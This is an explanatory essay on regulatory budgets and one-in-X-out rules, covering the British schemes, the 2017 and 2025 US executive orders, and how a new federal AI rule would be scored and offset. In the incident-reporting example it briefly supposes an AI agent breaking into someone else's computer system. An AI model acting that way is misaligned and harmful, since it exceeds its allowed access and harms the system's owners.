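# Regulatory budgets and one-in-X-out rules as constraints on AI rulemaking

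## What a regulatory budget is and how it differs from cost-benefit analysis

A regulatory budget is a limit, usually annual, on the total cost that an agency's new rules may impose on the public, net of the savings from rules the agency removes. A one-in-X-out rule is similar, but it requires the agency to remove X old rules for each new one. Britain adopted such rules in 2011 and 2013, and the United States followed in 2017, then adopted a ten-for-one version in 2025. These constraints apply to regulation in general, so an agency issuing an AI rule, meaning a binding requirement on the development, sale or use of AI systems, follows the same process as an agency writing rules on truck brakes or food labels.

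### How a US agency makes a rule

Congress often passes a statute with broad goals and leaves an agency to fill in the detailed requirements. The agency drafts a rule, publishes a notice of it in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), takes public comments, and then publishes a final version that has the force of law. These are the default steps under the Administrative Procedure Act, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021), they apply equally when an agency creates, amends or repeals a rule. So an agency that wants to repeal an old rule to make room for a new one has to go through notice and comment for the repeal as well.

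Agencies must also send every draft rule that counts as a "significant regulatory action" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). According to the Congressional Research Service, President Reagan set up this central review in 1981, and President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 kept much of it. A rule can be significant because of its economic effect (the familiar threshold is $100m or more a year) or its novelty. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, notes that the 1993 order extended review to rules that raise new legal or policy issues. A low-cost rule on a new technology can therefore require OIRA review. Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission were not subject to review until President Trump's Executive Order 14215 of 2025, according to *Why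 we need a regulatory budget*, a chapter from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that campaigns for such a budget.

OIRA's main test is cost-benefit analysis, which assesses whether a rule's benefits to society justify its costs. The analyst lists the rule's good and bad effects, puts a money value on each (such as what people would pay for a lower risk of illness), and uses a discount rate to convert future sums into a single figure in today's money, called the present value. The official wording is looser than this arithmetic suggests. In his 2011 restatement of the test, President Obama required "a reasoned determination" that benefits justify costs and acknowledged that some of both are difficult to quantify (Federal Register, 2011).

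Christopher DeMuth, who ran OIRA from 1981 to 1984, calls the cost-benefit test an elastic constraint in *Commentary on Jim Tozzi, "Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs"* (DeMuth 2020). By his account, OIRA has challenged agencies' calculations under every president, but has also approved rules it thought unjustified, because the President or Congress wanted them. Even a strict version of the test would not limit the number of rules, because it assesses each one separately.

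### Three devices

A regulatory budget has a stopping point, but people often use the term loosely for three devices that work differently. Suppose that in one year an agency's new rules cost the public *C* in total, and removing old rules saves *S*.

A regulatory budget proper is a cap on net cost. The cost of new rules minus the savings from removed rules may not exceed a figure that the government sets for the year, which can be positive, zero or negative. An offset measured in cost ties removals to each new rule, so a rule that costs $60m requires removals that save at least $60m, or some multiple of it. An offset measured in number counts rules regardless of their cost, so under a two-for-one requirement an agency that issues three rules must remove six.

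An agency can satisfy one of these and violate another, as three imaginary years show.

| What the agency does in the year | Cap on net cost of $100m | Offset in cost, dollar for dollar | Offset in number, two for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a $60m rule, removes nothing | Meets it (net $60m) | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Issues a $60m rule, removes one old rule that saves $60m | Meets it (net zero) | Meets it | Breaks it |
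| Issues a $150m rule, removes two old rules that save $1m each | Breaks it (net $148m) | Breaks it | Meets it |

The table omits the case of an agency that offsets the full cost of every new rule but still exceeds its cap. This can happen only if the cap is below zero, because full offsetting brings the agency's net cost for the year to zero or less. If *K* were −$50m, the agency in the middle row would have offset its rule in full and still be $50m over budget. The 2017 US order led to negative caps, alongside a two-for-one count.

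### Where the idea came from

The regulatory budget dates from the late 1970s, when inflation was high and new federal agencies had power over whole industries. In 1978, Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, suggested that the government keep a "shadow budget" of the money agencies require private firms to spend. *The Regulatory Budget in Theory and Practice* (Broughel 2021) notes that Crandall was probably the first proponent and that early support came from both parties.

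Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, turned the idea into a bill that same year and reintroduced it as S. 51 in 1979. *The Regulatory Budget Revisited* (Rosen and Callanan 2014) describes how it would have worked. Each November, every agency would report what compliance with its rules had cost in the past year and what it expected compliance to cost in the next. The President would recommend a maximum for each agency alongside the ordinary budget, and Congress would vote on the figures. The limits would cover existing rules as well as new ones. An agency that exceeded its limit would have to give Congress a "full explanation" but would face no penalty.

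The bill never passed, but Congress's Joint Economic Committee endorsed it in the committee's first unanimous report in twenty years, and President Carter's 1980 economic report conceded that such tools "may have to be developed". The chief promoter inside OMB was Jim Tozzi, a career official with a doctorate in economics, who edited a 1979 working paper on the subject. OMB circulated a draft law the next year. After Reagan took office, he adopted cost-benefit review instead, and two early advocates of the regulatory budget ran that review in the early 1980s, DeMuth as head of OIRA and Tozzi as a deputy.

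DeMuth thinks cost-benefit analysis prevailed over regulatory budgeting partly because the analysis also serves as a briefing. When a senator or a lobby complains to the White House about an obscure rule, the staff need to know within minutes what the rule does and how much it costs. A budget leaves those details with the agency.

Tozzi still urged Congress to bring back Bentsen's bill in *Regulatory Deossification Revisited*, and DeMuth still judged a budget worth pursuing in 2020 despite its measurement problems. Later advocates mostly dropped Bentsen's plan to cap the cost of every rule in force. Agencies would first have to estimate the cost of a federal code of more than 160,000 pages, so Rosen and Callanan favor an incremental budget, which covers only new or modified rules. The 2017 order set an incremental budget.

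### The case from opportunity cost

The argument for a cap starts from the fact that Congress appropriates the money an agency spends on its own staff and testing, but not the money the agency obliges firms and households to spend, which can be many times larger. DeMuth (1980), in *Constraining Regulatory Costs Part Two*, argued that agencies with a single mission and a fear of conspicuous disasters therefore regulate too strictly. They order the removal of 95 percent of a risk where removing 90 percent would have cost half as much. Such a rule can still pass a cost-benefit test, because the large benefits of removing the first 90 percent make up for the poor return on the last five.

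Under a cap, pursuing the last five percent means giving up some other rule the agency could have issued. This opportunity cost gives the agency a reason to rank its plans against each other. Suppose rule *i* has benefits *bᵢ* and costs *cᵢ*, and the agency wants to maximize total benefit while keeping total cost within *K*. It should sort its rules by benefit per dollar, *bᵢ*/*cᵢ*, and work down the list until the budget runs out. (Because it can't issue a fraction of a rule, it may have to compare a few combinations near the end.) Cost-benefit analysis amounts to a cutoff of 1 on that list, since any rule that returns more than a dollar of benefit per dollar of cost goes ahead. A binding cap raises the cutoff above 1. Tozzi (1979), in *Towards a Regulatory Budget*, states the same condition for programs that an agency can expand or shrink by degrees: the last dollar of compliance cost should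 buy equal protection in each of them.

Whether a benefit-cost cutoff above 1 is an improvement depends on whether the agency's estimates can be trusted. If an agency habitually reports twice the true benefits, a cutoff of 2 corrects the error. If its estimates are honest, the same cutoff rejects some rules whose benefits exceed their costs. Advocates of regulatory budgets accept this. DeMuth grants that if regulation only ever corrected market failures, a limit on its cost could only do harm, and the working paper that Tozzi edited concludes that a budget is neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient regulation. An agency could stay within its budget and still spend all of it on popular rules that do little good.

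The legal scholar Yair Listokin has analyzed more generally when a numerical limit works better than a standard. For example, a professor can tell graders to give an A to all excellent work (a standard) or to give out ten As (a numerical limit). In DeMuth's summary of Listokin, the fixed number tends to do better when there are many candidates of fairly similar quality, when the person setting it has a good idea of how many there are and how good they are on average, and when the people applying it are biased. DeMuth thinks the Environmental Protection Agency meets these conditions. If the person setting the limit knows little about what rules are coming, the limit may be far too high or too low.

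A regulatory budget also depends on what counts as a cost. A workable budget has to rely mostly on observable spending, and DeMuth warned that agencies would respond by shifting to costs that nobody records. Spending on pollution controls appears in a firm's accounts, but the loss from a factory that a ban kept anyone from building does not. Even when an agency acts in good faith, it can be unclear how to count a cost. In 2018 the Department of Agriculture issued a labeling rule for bioengineered food, with compliance costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year and estimated health and environmental benefits of zero. But the rule displaced a Vermont law that would have cost food makers more. DeMuth points out that this relief could be counted as a benefit or, just as reasonably, as a saving that offsets the rule's entire cost. Cost-benefit analysis gives the same net result either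 way, but under a cap on costs, the rule uses up hundreds of millions of dollars of allowance if the relief is counted as a benefit and none if it is counted as a saving.

### A worked example

Take an agency with a cap of $100m a year and three rules ready to issue (all figures are annual).

| Rule | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60m | $180m | $120m | 3.0 |
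| B | $50m | $100m | $50m | 2.0 |
| C | $40m | $100m | $60m | 2.5 |

All three rules pass cost-benefit analysis. Without a cap, the agency issues all of them, at a cost of $150m and for a net benefit of $230m. Under the $100m cap, it can issue A and C, which cost exactly $100m and bring a net benefit of $180m. A and B together would exceed the cap, at $110m. B and C would fit, at $90m, but would bring a net benefit of only $110m. The cap gives the agency a reason to choose the better pair but doesn't require it to.

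That leaves B, which would make society $50m better off but doesn't fit in the budget. To issue it, the agency needs an offset, which means it must remove or loosen existing rules to save at least $50m.

Suppose the agency finds an old rule whose repeal would save $50m and give up $20m of benefits. The repeal is worth $30m and B is worth $50m, so the swap is worth $80m. Supporters of regulatory budgets hope for this outcome. The agency could have repealed the bad rule at any time, and the need to make room for B gave it a motive. Suppose instead that the repeal gives up $120m of benefits. The repeal then loses $70m while B still brings $50m, so the swap leaves the public $20m worse off than if the agency had done nothing.

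Both swaps count the same under the budget, since each adds $50m in costs and removes $50m. These costs cancel, so the value of each swap is the new rule's benefits minus the old rule's, which is $100m − $20m = $80m in the first case and $100m − $120m = −$20m in the second. The value of an offset therefore depends on benefits that the budget does not count.

An obvious safeguard is to keep cost-benefit analysis alongside the cap and apply it to the repeal too. Done honestly, this would prevent the bad swap, because the repeal gives up $120m in benefits to save $50m in costs. The law professor Eric Posner has suggested going further and measuring the budget itself in net benefits, so that each agency has an account that good rules add to and bad rules subtract from. The first swap would then add $80m and the second would subtract $20m. Rosen and Callanan report that most commentators prefer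 to count only costs, largely because benefits are harder to measure and easier to manipulate.

Both remedies need an estimate of the old rule's benefits, and usually there isn't one. US agencies finalized 12,796 rules from 2020 to 2023, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. OMB's reports for those years cover 330 major rules, only 50 of which had dollar estimates of both benefits and costs.

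## What the British rules and the 2017 US order achieved

A government can stay within a regulatory budget while issuing new rules as fast as before, and it can cut costs to business in ways that leave the public worse off. Assessing the British and American policies therefore requires checking separately whether new rules slowed, whether measured costs fell, and whether welfare improved, meaning that the savings were worth more than the benefits people gave up. Both governments published a great deal about costs but very little about benefits.

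### How the British rules worked

Britain's coalition government introduced one-in-one-out on January 1, 2011. A department that wanted to impose a cost on business had to find savings for business at least as large. On January 1, 2013 the government raised the requirement to two pounds of savings for each pound of cost. In 2016 its Conservative successor raised it to three pounds for measures outside the party's manifesto. All three versions required departments to offset costs, not to remove a set number of rules as the names suggest.

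Under the British rules, a measure's score was its yearly net cost to business, which was the direct costs it imposed on firms and voluntary organizations minus the direct savings it brought them. In *Burden Reduction*, Ollerenshaw (2023) reports that extending health and safety law to ships and hovercraft counted as an "in" of £0.1m, while abolishing the paper tax disc that drivers had to display in their cars counted as an "out" of £6.76m.

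Departments estimated these figures in advance in impact assessments. An independent advisory body, the Regulatory Policy Committee, checked the estimates, and a cabinet subcommittee had to approve the measure. But at least in the early years, officials did not have to send the Regulatory Policy Committee measures they judged exempt, so nobody outside the department checked those judgments.

The exemptions were broad, covering taxes and any rule that implemented European Union law without going beyond it. From the 2017 Parliament onward, they also covered measures that cost or saved business less than £5m a year. Ollerenshaw classified 9,150 statutory instruments (the orders through which British ministers make most detailed law) from 2010 to 2019. More than half were outside the schemes, often because they dealt with the government's own affairs, and another quarter were exempt. Only 609,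 or about one in fifteen, were scored as an in, an out or zero net cost.

Her yearly counts show little sign that new rules slowed. Ministers made 1,079 of these instruments in 2010, before the first scheme began, and averaged about 1,100 a year from 2011 to 2015. Most placed no burden on business, so the number of ins is a better guide, and it rose from 16 in 2011 to 30 in 2015. In 2016 the total fell to 700. If offsetting had caused the drop, departments would probably have been looking for rules to remove, but outs also fell, from 44 to 28, and there was only one in 2019.

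### What lay behind the £10bn

The British government estimated that it cut the cost of regulation to business by £10bn over the 2010–15 Parliament, or about £2bn a year. *The Business Impact Target* (2016), by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that ten changes accounted for more than 90 percent of this saving. One relaxed the audit requirements for small companies. Another changed the inflation index that pension schemes use to raise benefits, which saved employers money because pensions would grow more slowly. The estimate counted this saving but not the matching loss to pensioners.

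Many of the savings also may not have come from the offset rule. Ollerenshaw checked the papers accompanying each out for ministers' reasons. Among the outs whose stated purpose was to reduce burdens, the largest saving was £23.94m, from a change to training requirements for truck and bus drivers. Measures with other purposes produced much larger savings. Changes to the Energy Company Obligation, which sets targets for energy suppliers, were counted as saving £604m, and a narrower legal definition of investment advice as saving £415m. Ministers would presumably have made these changes without the rule, but departments could still set the savings against new costs.

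The choice of what to count mattered even more. Of the 951 regulatory decisions in the 2010–15 Parliament, 46 percent did not count toward the £10bn. The next government claimed net savings of £0.9bn by June 2016, but its decisions outside the tally over the same period would cost business £8.3bn. About half of that was the National Living Wage, a higher minimum wage, which ministers left out because, they said, they had cut business taxes to compensate. Together, the counted and uncounted decisions raised costs to business by £7.4bn.

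The five pence charge on plastic bags shows how much a change in scoring could alter the total. Officials expected shops to make a net gain, because they would buy fewer bags and could cover their administrative costs from the charge before giving the rest to charity. Under one-in-two-out, the measure scored zero because it was a new regulation. By the time it took effect, a new scoring system counted it as a saving of £1,017m, more than the £0.9bn total that the government had claimed by June 2016.

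The auditors concluded that the scope was "open to manipulation". They were more positive about the estimates. All ten impact assessments they examined clearly broke down the costs and benefits to business, and they called the Regulatory Policy Committee's checks thorough. But departments seldom went back to see whether the forecasts had come true. Of 83 decisions from 2011 that counted toward the tally, departments had completed independently checked reviews of two.

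There is hardly any evidence about the effects on welfare. The Regulatory Policy Committee looked at a set of impact assessments in 2014 and found that only a third dealt rigorously with effects on wider society. It had no power to reject the others on that ground. Half of the 14 departments told the National Audit Office that deregulation conflicted with their policy aims. The auditors credited the scheme with making officials pay more attention to what regulation costs business, but Amyas Morse, then head of the office, said that a system set up to let the government hit its target "misses the point".

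### How the British target ended

From 2016 the law required each government to set a Business Impact Target, a limit on the change in business costs over a whole Parliament. Officials measured progress by adding up each measure's net cost over its first five years. The 2010–15 row in the table predates this target.

| Parliament | Aim | Reported change in costs to business |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–15 | Offset each new cost | Fell £10bn |
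| 2015–17 | Cut £10bn by 2020 | Fell £6.6bn |
| 2017–19 | Cut £9bn | Rose £7.8bn |
| 2019 to August 2023 | No increase | Rose £17bn |

The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) gives the last figure, £17bn, as an annual increase. This seems inconsistent with the office's own review of about 100 impact assessments from 2020 to 2024, which put the rise at close to £3bn a year. The £17bn is more likely a five-year total, since the target was based on total costs over five years.

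The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checked the figures, wrote in *One-In, Some-Out* (2021) that missing the target seemed to have had little effect on ministers' decisions. It gave the example of limits on stakes at gambling machines, which would cost business more than the Red Tape Challenge, a three-year campaign to find rules to scrap, had saved in total. Ministers accepted the cost because they wanted to protect people from gambling losses. The committee expected the same to happen with rules to cut greenhouse gas emissions. It warned against a return to offsetting unless the government also had a plan to find large enough savings.

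In 2022 the British government decided against bringing back one-in-X-out. Ollerenshaw reports that the government judged the rule inconsistent with good regulation for "a new wave of technological revolution" and for its climate goals. The government abandoned the Business Impact Target in 2023.

The present government's target, announced in March 2025, is narrower. The government aims to cut the administrative burden of regulation by 25 percent by the end of the Parliament, saving £5.6bn a year from an estimated £22.4bn. Administrative burden is the extra cost of showing that one has complied. For a landlord, it includes the cost of obtaining an energy certificate but not the cost of insulating the building to earn a better one. The target therefore does not limit most of the cost of a demanding new rule. It is more like a program of 2005–10, which reported a 27 percent cut in administrative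 burdens, than like one-in-one-out.

In January 2026 the National Audit Office reported that officials considered the target "off track". Departments had no individual targets, and about two-thirds of the planned legislation that had a cost estimate would raise costs for business. According to the UK government's *Technical annex*, a later progress report, measures already in force save a net £1.46bn a year, and planned ones would bring that to £2.04bn, or 36 percent of the target. The count leaves out taxes and building safety rules. Britain has had at least ten initiatives of this kind since 2005, and the departments in charge have not formally evaluated the earlier ones to learn why some worked better than others.

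### Executive Order 13771

President Trump signed Executive Order 13771 on January 30, 2017. Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarized how it worked in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump* (2019), the decision that ended the main lawsuit against it. The order combined all three devices. An agency that proposed or issued a new rule had to identify at least two old ones to repeal. It also had to offset the new rule's cost by eliminating costs from at least two earlier rules, and keep its net cost for the year within a cap. The cap was zero in fiscal 2017, and the budget office set it for each agency after that.

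The budget office's guidance filled in the details:

- Only significant regulatory actions and significant guidance documents used up an agency's allowance, while a deregulatory action of any size could count on the other side.
- Agencies counted the cost of compliance over a rule's whole life, as a present value, and left out its benefits to the public.
- They could bank savings for later years.
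- An agency facing a legal deadline could issue its rule first and find the offsets afterward.
- An agency could not give the order as its reason for repealing a rule. It had to justify each repeal on other grounds.

By the government's own accounts, agencies reduced regulatory costs on net every year, saving $8.1bn in fiscal 2017 and $198.6bn over the four years to 2020. These sums are present values, not yearly savings. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021.

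### The count and the cap

The White House advertised the order mainly by its ratio, claiming 22 deregulatory actions for every regulatory one in fiscal 2017. Anthony Campau, chief of staff at OIRA from 2017 to 2019, helped design the system. In *Regulatory Budgeting in the U.S. Federal Government* (2022), he argues that the ratio was the wrong thing to advertise, calling the two-for-one count the "minor" requirement and the cost cap the "major" one.

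By his account, OIRA made the count easy to satisfy to encourage reforms of every size. An agency that withdrew a proposal that had never taken effect earned an "out" but no cost savings, which required a published analysis. Enabling rules, which permit a previously barred activity, could also count as deregulatory, and agencies counted rules that allowed more frequent commercial space launches this way. OIRA reviewed agencies' plans as a whole rather than making them pair each new rule with particular repeals.

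In *Deregulatory Deceptions*, Coglianese, Sarin and Shapiro (2020) objected that the official ratio set small repeals against significant new rules. They made their own count from the agendas in which agencies list their rulemaking, leaving out withdrawn proposals, and found three completed actions for every one that an agency had labeled deregulatory. Because agendas include much routine business, the ratio for economically significant actions (those above the $100m threshold) is more informative, and it was about one to one. They also checked President Trump's claim to have removed nearly 25,000 pages of regulations against the length of the federal code, which grew from 185,053 pages in 2016 to 185,984 at the end of 2019.

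Campau concedes part of this. When OIRA compared only significant actions in fiscal 2018, the official ratio fell from 12-to-1 to 4-to-1. Critics and supporters of deregulation largely agree that new rulemaking slowed. Coglianese and colleagues accept that the Trump administration adopted fewer significant rules than other recent administrations. A review of Trump's first two years published by the ACCF, a pro-business research group, found far fewer new rules than under Obama or George W. Bush, but slow progress in removing old ones. Nobody has separated the order's effect from that of appointing officials who wanted to regulate less and would have issued fewer rules anyway.

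The cost figures are harder to judge. Campau notes that critics have mostly criticized the ratio rather than the $198.6bn figure. One reason may be that OIRA's annual reports did not give the cost or saving of each action, so outsiders had to look through the individual rules. Campau recommends that future reports include these figures.

Some of the savings credited to agencies are open to question. Agencies received credit for delaying a rule, as with the Labor Department's fiduciary rule on retirement advice, and for rules that Congress had repealed. They also received credit when they issued a deregulatory rule, even if a court later struck it down. The R Street Institute's *On Deregulation, Trump Has Achieved Little* cites a count in which the administration's agencies had won only four of 59 cases.

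Agencies and OIRA also argued constantly over the baseline for measuring a rule's cost. When Congress orders an agency to write a rule, the agency can report that the rule costs almost nothing if its baseline is a world in which the statute already applies, because it can then attribute nearly all of the cost to Congress. If the baseline is a world without the statute, it must report the full cost. Campau says that choosing the wrong baseline could change a rule's score dramatically, and that the disputes were an obstacle to applying the order consistently.

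Campau answers the charge that the order ignored benefits by noting that ordinary cost-benefit review stayed in force, so an agency repealing a significant rule still had to account for the benefits it was giving up. This is a fair point about procedure, but it doesn't show that the repeals were worth making, and the $198.6bn total counts only costs. Coglianese and colleagues found no demonstrable boost to the economy from deregulation. They thought weaker environmental rules could do substantial harm, but that it was too early to assess the overall effect. Even a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mostly agreed with a Public Citizen author who had called the two-for-one policy a failure.

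### The lawsuit

The consumer group Public Citizen sued in February 2017 with an environmental group and a union. They argued that the order exceeded the President's powers and broke the law on rulemaking. The court never decided whether they were right because they failed to prove standing, which required showing that the order had harmed an identifiable member of their groups and that striking it down would help that member.

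The plaintiffs' best example was a proposed rule to make all new cars carry radios that exchange signals to avoid crashes. These radios work well only if most cars have them, so a driver can't get the protection just by buying one. The proposal's cost far exceeded the Department of Transportation's allowance, and Judge Moss noted in an earlier ruling that the department would probably need decades to bank enough savings. He found it plausible that the order was delaying the rule and let the plaintiffs collect evidence. But according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump* (2019), the department attested that the order had played no role in the delay, and the plaintiffs could not show otherwise.

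Moss dismissed the case in December 2019. He wrote that it was "plausible, and perhaps likely" that the order had delayed or derailed some rules that would have helped the plaintiffs' members. But those rules were hard to identify, because agencies did not have to tell the public when they shelved a rule because of the order, and they often had other reasons to wait. Public Citizen told the magazine Safety+Health in January 2020 that it would not appeal. That April, in *State of California v. Trump* (D.D.C. 2020), Moss also dismissed a challenge by California, Oregon and Minnesota for lack of jurisdiction.

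Researchers can count the rules that agencies issued, but because of the same secrecy they have no list of the rules the cap stopped, so they cannot add up the benefits the public missed.

### State budgets that count rules

Broughel compares the federal regulatory budget with those of several American states. The states mostly use measures much simpler than cost, such as the number of rules, and apply them to all or nearly all of the rules in force. The 2017 order capped only the cost of new rules, and the cap did not cover many of them. Broughel finds that the states have done better at holding down the volume of regulation and that some have reduced it.

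Simplicity probably helps, because an agency has less room to dispute whether a rule is still on the books than to dispute an estimate of its cost. But almost none of the states try to measure cost, so they can't say how much their cuts saved. Broughel would like the states to adopt cost analysis and the federal government to include its existing rules in its regulatory budget, with simpler measures where cost estimates are impractical.

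He also rejects the complaint that a cost budget neglects benefits. He thinks that the cost side of an analysis mostly records market outcomes, and that these determine welfare in the long run. A reader who values cleaner air or fewer deaths apart from any effect on growth has little reason to accept this.

Broughel predicted in 2021 that a future administration would almost certainly revive the federal regulatory budget. President Trump did so in 2025, with a ratio of ten rules removed for each new one.

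## How the 2025 ten-for-one order would treat a new AI rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 14192 on January 31, 2025. Its text, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, does not mention AI, so an agency writing an AI rule faces the same limits as any other agency. There are three of them:

- **A count.** An agency that proposes or issues a new rule must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal.
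- **An offset in cost.** The agency must cover the new rule's cost with savings from at least ten earlier rules.
- **A cap.** From fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the director of OMB gives each agency a yearly allowance for its net cost. The allowance can be positive or negative. For fiscal 2025 the order only told agencies to bring their net cost "significantly less than zero".

The order also limits when an agency can act. An agency may not issue a rule that is missing from the latest Unified Agenda, the government's published list of planned rules, unless a law requires the rule or the OMB director approves it in writing. The administration published one agenda in September 2025 and the next in July 2026. An agency that decided in October 2025 to respond to a new AI hazard would have had to wait nine months to list the rule or ask the director for permission.

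### What uses up the budget and what adds to it

In March 2025, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of OIRA, defined the order's terms in memo M-25-20, *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025). The memo kept the uneven accounting of the 2017 order. An agency has to offset only final significant regulatory actions and significant guidance documents that impose a total cost above zero, so minor rules need no offsets even if they each cost industry a little. But the agency earns credit for any deregulatory action, defined as a final action with a total cost below zero, however small. A hundred minor simplifications would therefore earn enough credit, by count, for ten significant rules.

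A modest AI rule would probably need offsets, because OIRA can call even a low-cost rule significant if it is novel. Clark warned agencies not to assume that a rule listed as minor would stay that way, and told them to get OIRA's decision before publishing. Issuing guidance instead wouldn't avoid the offset requirement, which also covers significant guidance that imposes costs. A truly voluntary framework presumably wouldn't need offsets, since it imposes no costs.

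Independent agencies also have to comply with the order, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which might both regulate commercial uses of AI. The Federal Reserve has to comply when it supervises banks but not when it sets monetary policy.

Agencies can bank both surplus actions and surplus savings, and neither expires. A cabinet department counts as one agency, so its bureaus can share credits freely. Before submitting a rule for review, an agency short of credits can ask the OMB director in writing for a transfer from another agency. An agency that still misses its targets at the end of the fiscal year has 30 days to send OMB a plan for catching up. As under the 2017 order, an agency can't justify repealing a rule by citing the need for an offset.

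### A $40m incident-reporting rule

Suppose an agency wants to require AI developers to report serious failures, such as an AI agent breaking into someone else's computer system. Compliance would cost $40m a year in 2024 dollars, and the agency assumes the rule will last forever. OIRA finds the rule significant because it is novel.

Under Clark's guidance the agency must convert these costs into a present value at a discount rate of 7 percent a year. In millions of dollars, that is

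40/1.07 + 40/1.07² + 40/1.07³ + … = 40/0.07 ≈ 571.

So the rule needs ten deregulatory actions that together save at least $571m in present value. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the official accounts for fiscal 2025, reverses the conversion by multiplying a present value calculated in perpetuity by 0.07 to get the annual figure.

The sum depends on when the costs start, because agencies discount everything back to 2024. The $571m figure assumes a first payment at the end of 2025. If the first payment comes at the end of 2027, the agency discounts the whole stream by two more years and records about $499m. Agencies discount savings in the same way, so a repeal that takes effect later produces a smaller recorded saving.

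The ten offsets would have to save an average of $57m each, or $4m a year forever. One repeal could supply nearly all the savings, and nine trivial ones could make up the count. If the savings lasted only ten years, they would have to total about $81m a year to cover a permanent cost of $40m a year.

Now suppose the reports prevent $100m of harm a year. The rule then passes cost-benefit analysis, which remains in force, with a net benefit of $60m a year. But the prevented harm doesn't count as savings under the budget, so the agency still needs $571m of savings. If the agency hires people to read the reports, their cost may count against the rule as well, because Clark treats extra resources used by the government as a regulatory cost.

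The cap could loosen or tighten the requirement. Clark defined an offset as one "consistent with" the agency's allowance, so an agency with no other new rules would presumably need savings of $371m if its allowance were $200m, and $771m if it were −$200m. Either way, it would need ten deregulatory actions.

### If Congress requires the rule, or security is the reason for it

Suppose instead that Congress had passed a law telling the agency to issue the incident-reporting rule within 18 months. The rule would meet Clark's definition of a statutorily required rule, because the law sets both an explicit requirement and an explicit timeframe. The agency could issue the rule on time without finding offsets first. But it would have to find them "as soon as practicable thereafter", so the deadline would postpone the $571m without reducing it.

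The agency couldn't reduce the figure by attributing the cost to Congress, either. Campau described a dispute over the baseline, which Clark settled by telling agencies to measure costs against conditions before the statute. The full cost therefore counts as the agency's.

The extra time may not cover everything in the rule. If Congress required reports that cost $30m a year and the agency added its own requirements costing another $10m a year, the agency might have to offset the cost of its own requirements, about $143m in present value, by the ordinary date.

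The order exempts rules issued for a military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs function, so a security rule could be fully exempt. But Clark narrowed the national and homeland security exemption with a two-part test. The agency's cost-benefit analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For a binding rule, OIRA and the agency must also agree that it qualifies for the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency skip notice and comment when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

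Our incident-reporting rule might meet the first part of the test if its main purpose were to stop AI-assisted attacks on power grids. It would have trouble meeting the second part if the agency had time to take the usual public comments. The agency could have a good security argument and still need all ten offsets.

In practice the exemption may be wider than this reading suggests. The American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), an analysis by a center-right think tank, lists two planned rules on reporting cyber incidents that closely resemble the hypothetical one. One covers critical infrastructure and is estimated to cost $1.3bn, and the other covers federal contractors and is estimated to cost $7.2bn. The forum marks both as able to claim some exemption, although both had already gone through the proposal stage, which the good cause exception lets agencies skip. OIRA may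 read the test generously, or the agencies may be relying on other grounds, such as a statutory deadline.

Two smaller exemptions would rarely help an AI rule. In an emergency, an agency can generally act first but must find the offsets later. OIRA can also exempt rules with very small costs. Clark's example is a novel rule whose costs, spread over many people, have a present value of $50,000. That equals $3,500 a year forever, which is less than the cost of employing one compliance officer.

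The most important exemption for AI may be political. Under the order, the OMB director must exempt any rule or category of rules if the White House chief of staff or the deputy chief of staff for policy requests it. An administration that wanted an AI rule could therefore issue it without offsets, so the order mainly limits rules that an agency wants more than the White House does.

### Existing AI policy and the budget

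The federal government's general instructions on AI rules say little about how to offset the costs of a new rule. During Trump's first term, OMB director Russell Vought told agencies in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper" AI innovation and to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. He also asked them to compare the risks of an AI system with those of whatever it would replace, and to consider pilot programs, waivers and voluntary standards before binding rules.

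Vought's memo, M-21-06, mentions the 2017 order once, in a technical appendix. There, he told agencies to find existing rules that kept useful AI systems off the market and remove the barriers through deregulatory actions "consistent with" the order. The appendix doesn't explain how to find offsets for a new AI rule. Agencies had until May 2021 to submit plans listing any AI rules they were considering, but by then President Biden had revoked the 2017 order. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) states only that the department had no information to report.

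The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also treats AI as a reason to find savings under the regulatory budget. It directs OMB to work with agencies, consistent with the ten-for-one order, to revise or repeal rules and guidance that unnecessarily hinder AI.

### How actual AI measures would score

The Department of Health and Human Services proposed one such saving in December 2025, in a rule known as HTI-5. It would drop a 2024 requirement that certified health-record software come with "model cards", which describe how the software's AI tools were built and tested. A final rule would count as one deregulatory action, with savings. But Clark limits those savings. An agency that repeals a recent rule generally can't claim more than it had predicted the rule would cost, and it can't count money that companies have already spent. The value of the cards to doctors would matter in the cost-benefit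 analysis but wouldn't reduce the department's credit.

Enabling rules can produce much larger savings. In 2025, the Transportation Department set out plans to amend vehicle standards that assume a human driver, such as those on windshield wipers, so that manufacturers could more easily sell cars without manual controls. Under Clark's guidance, the saving from an enabling rule is the full value of the activity that the old rule prevented. Agencies calculate this as consumer surplus (what buyers would have paid beyond the price) plus producer surplus (what sellers earn above their variable costs), minus fixed costs.

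Suppose a rule of this kind gives car buyers a surplus of $100m a year and manufacturers $60m, with fixed costs of $20m a year. The net gain of $140m a year has a present value of $2bn, enough to offset the cost of three incident-reporting rules. The order would count the $100m a year that car buyers gain from lifting a restriction as a saving, but it would count $100m a year of prevented harm from AI failures as a benefit, which offsets no costs.

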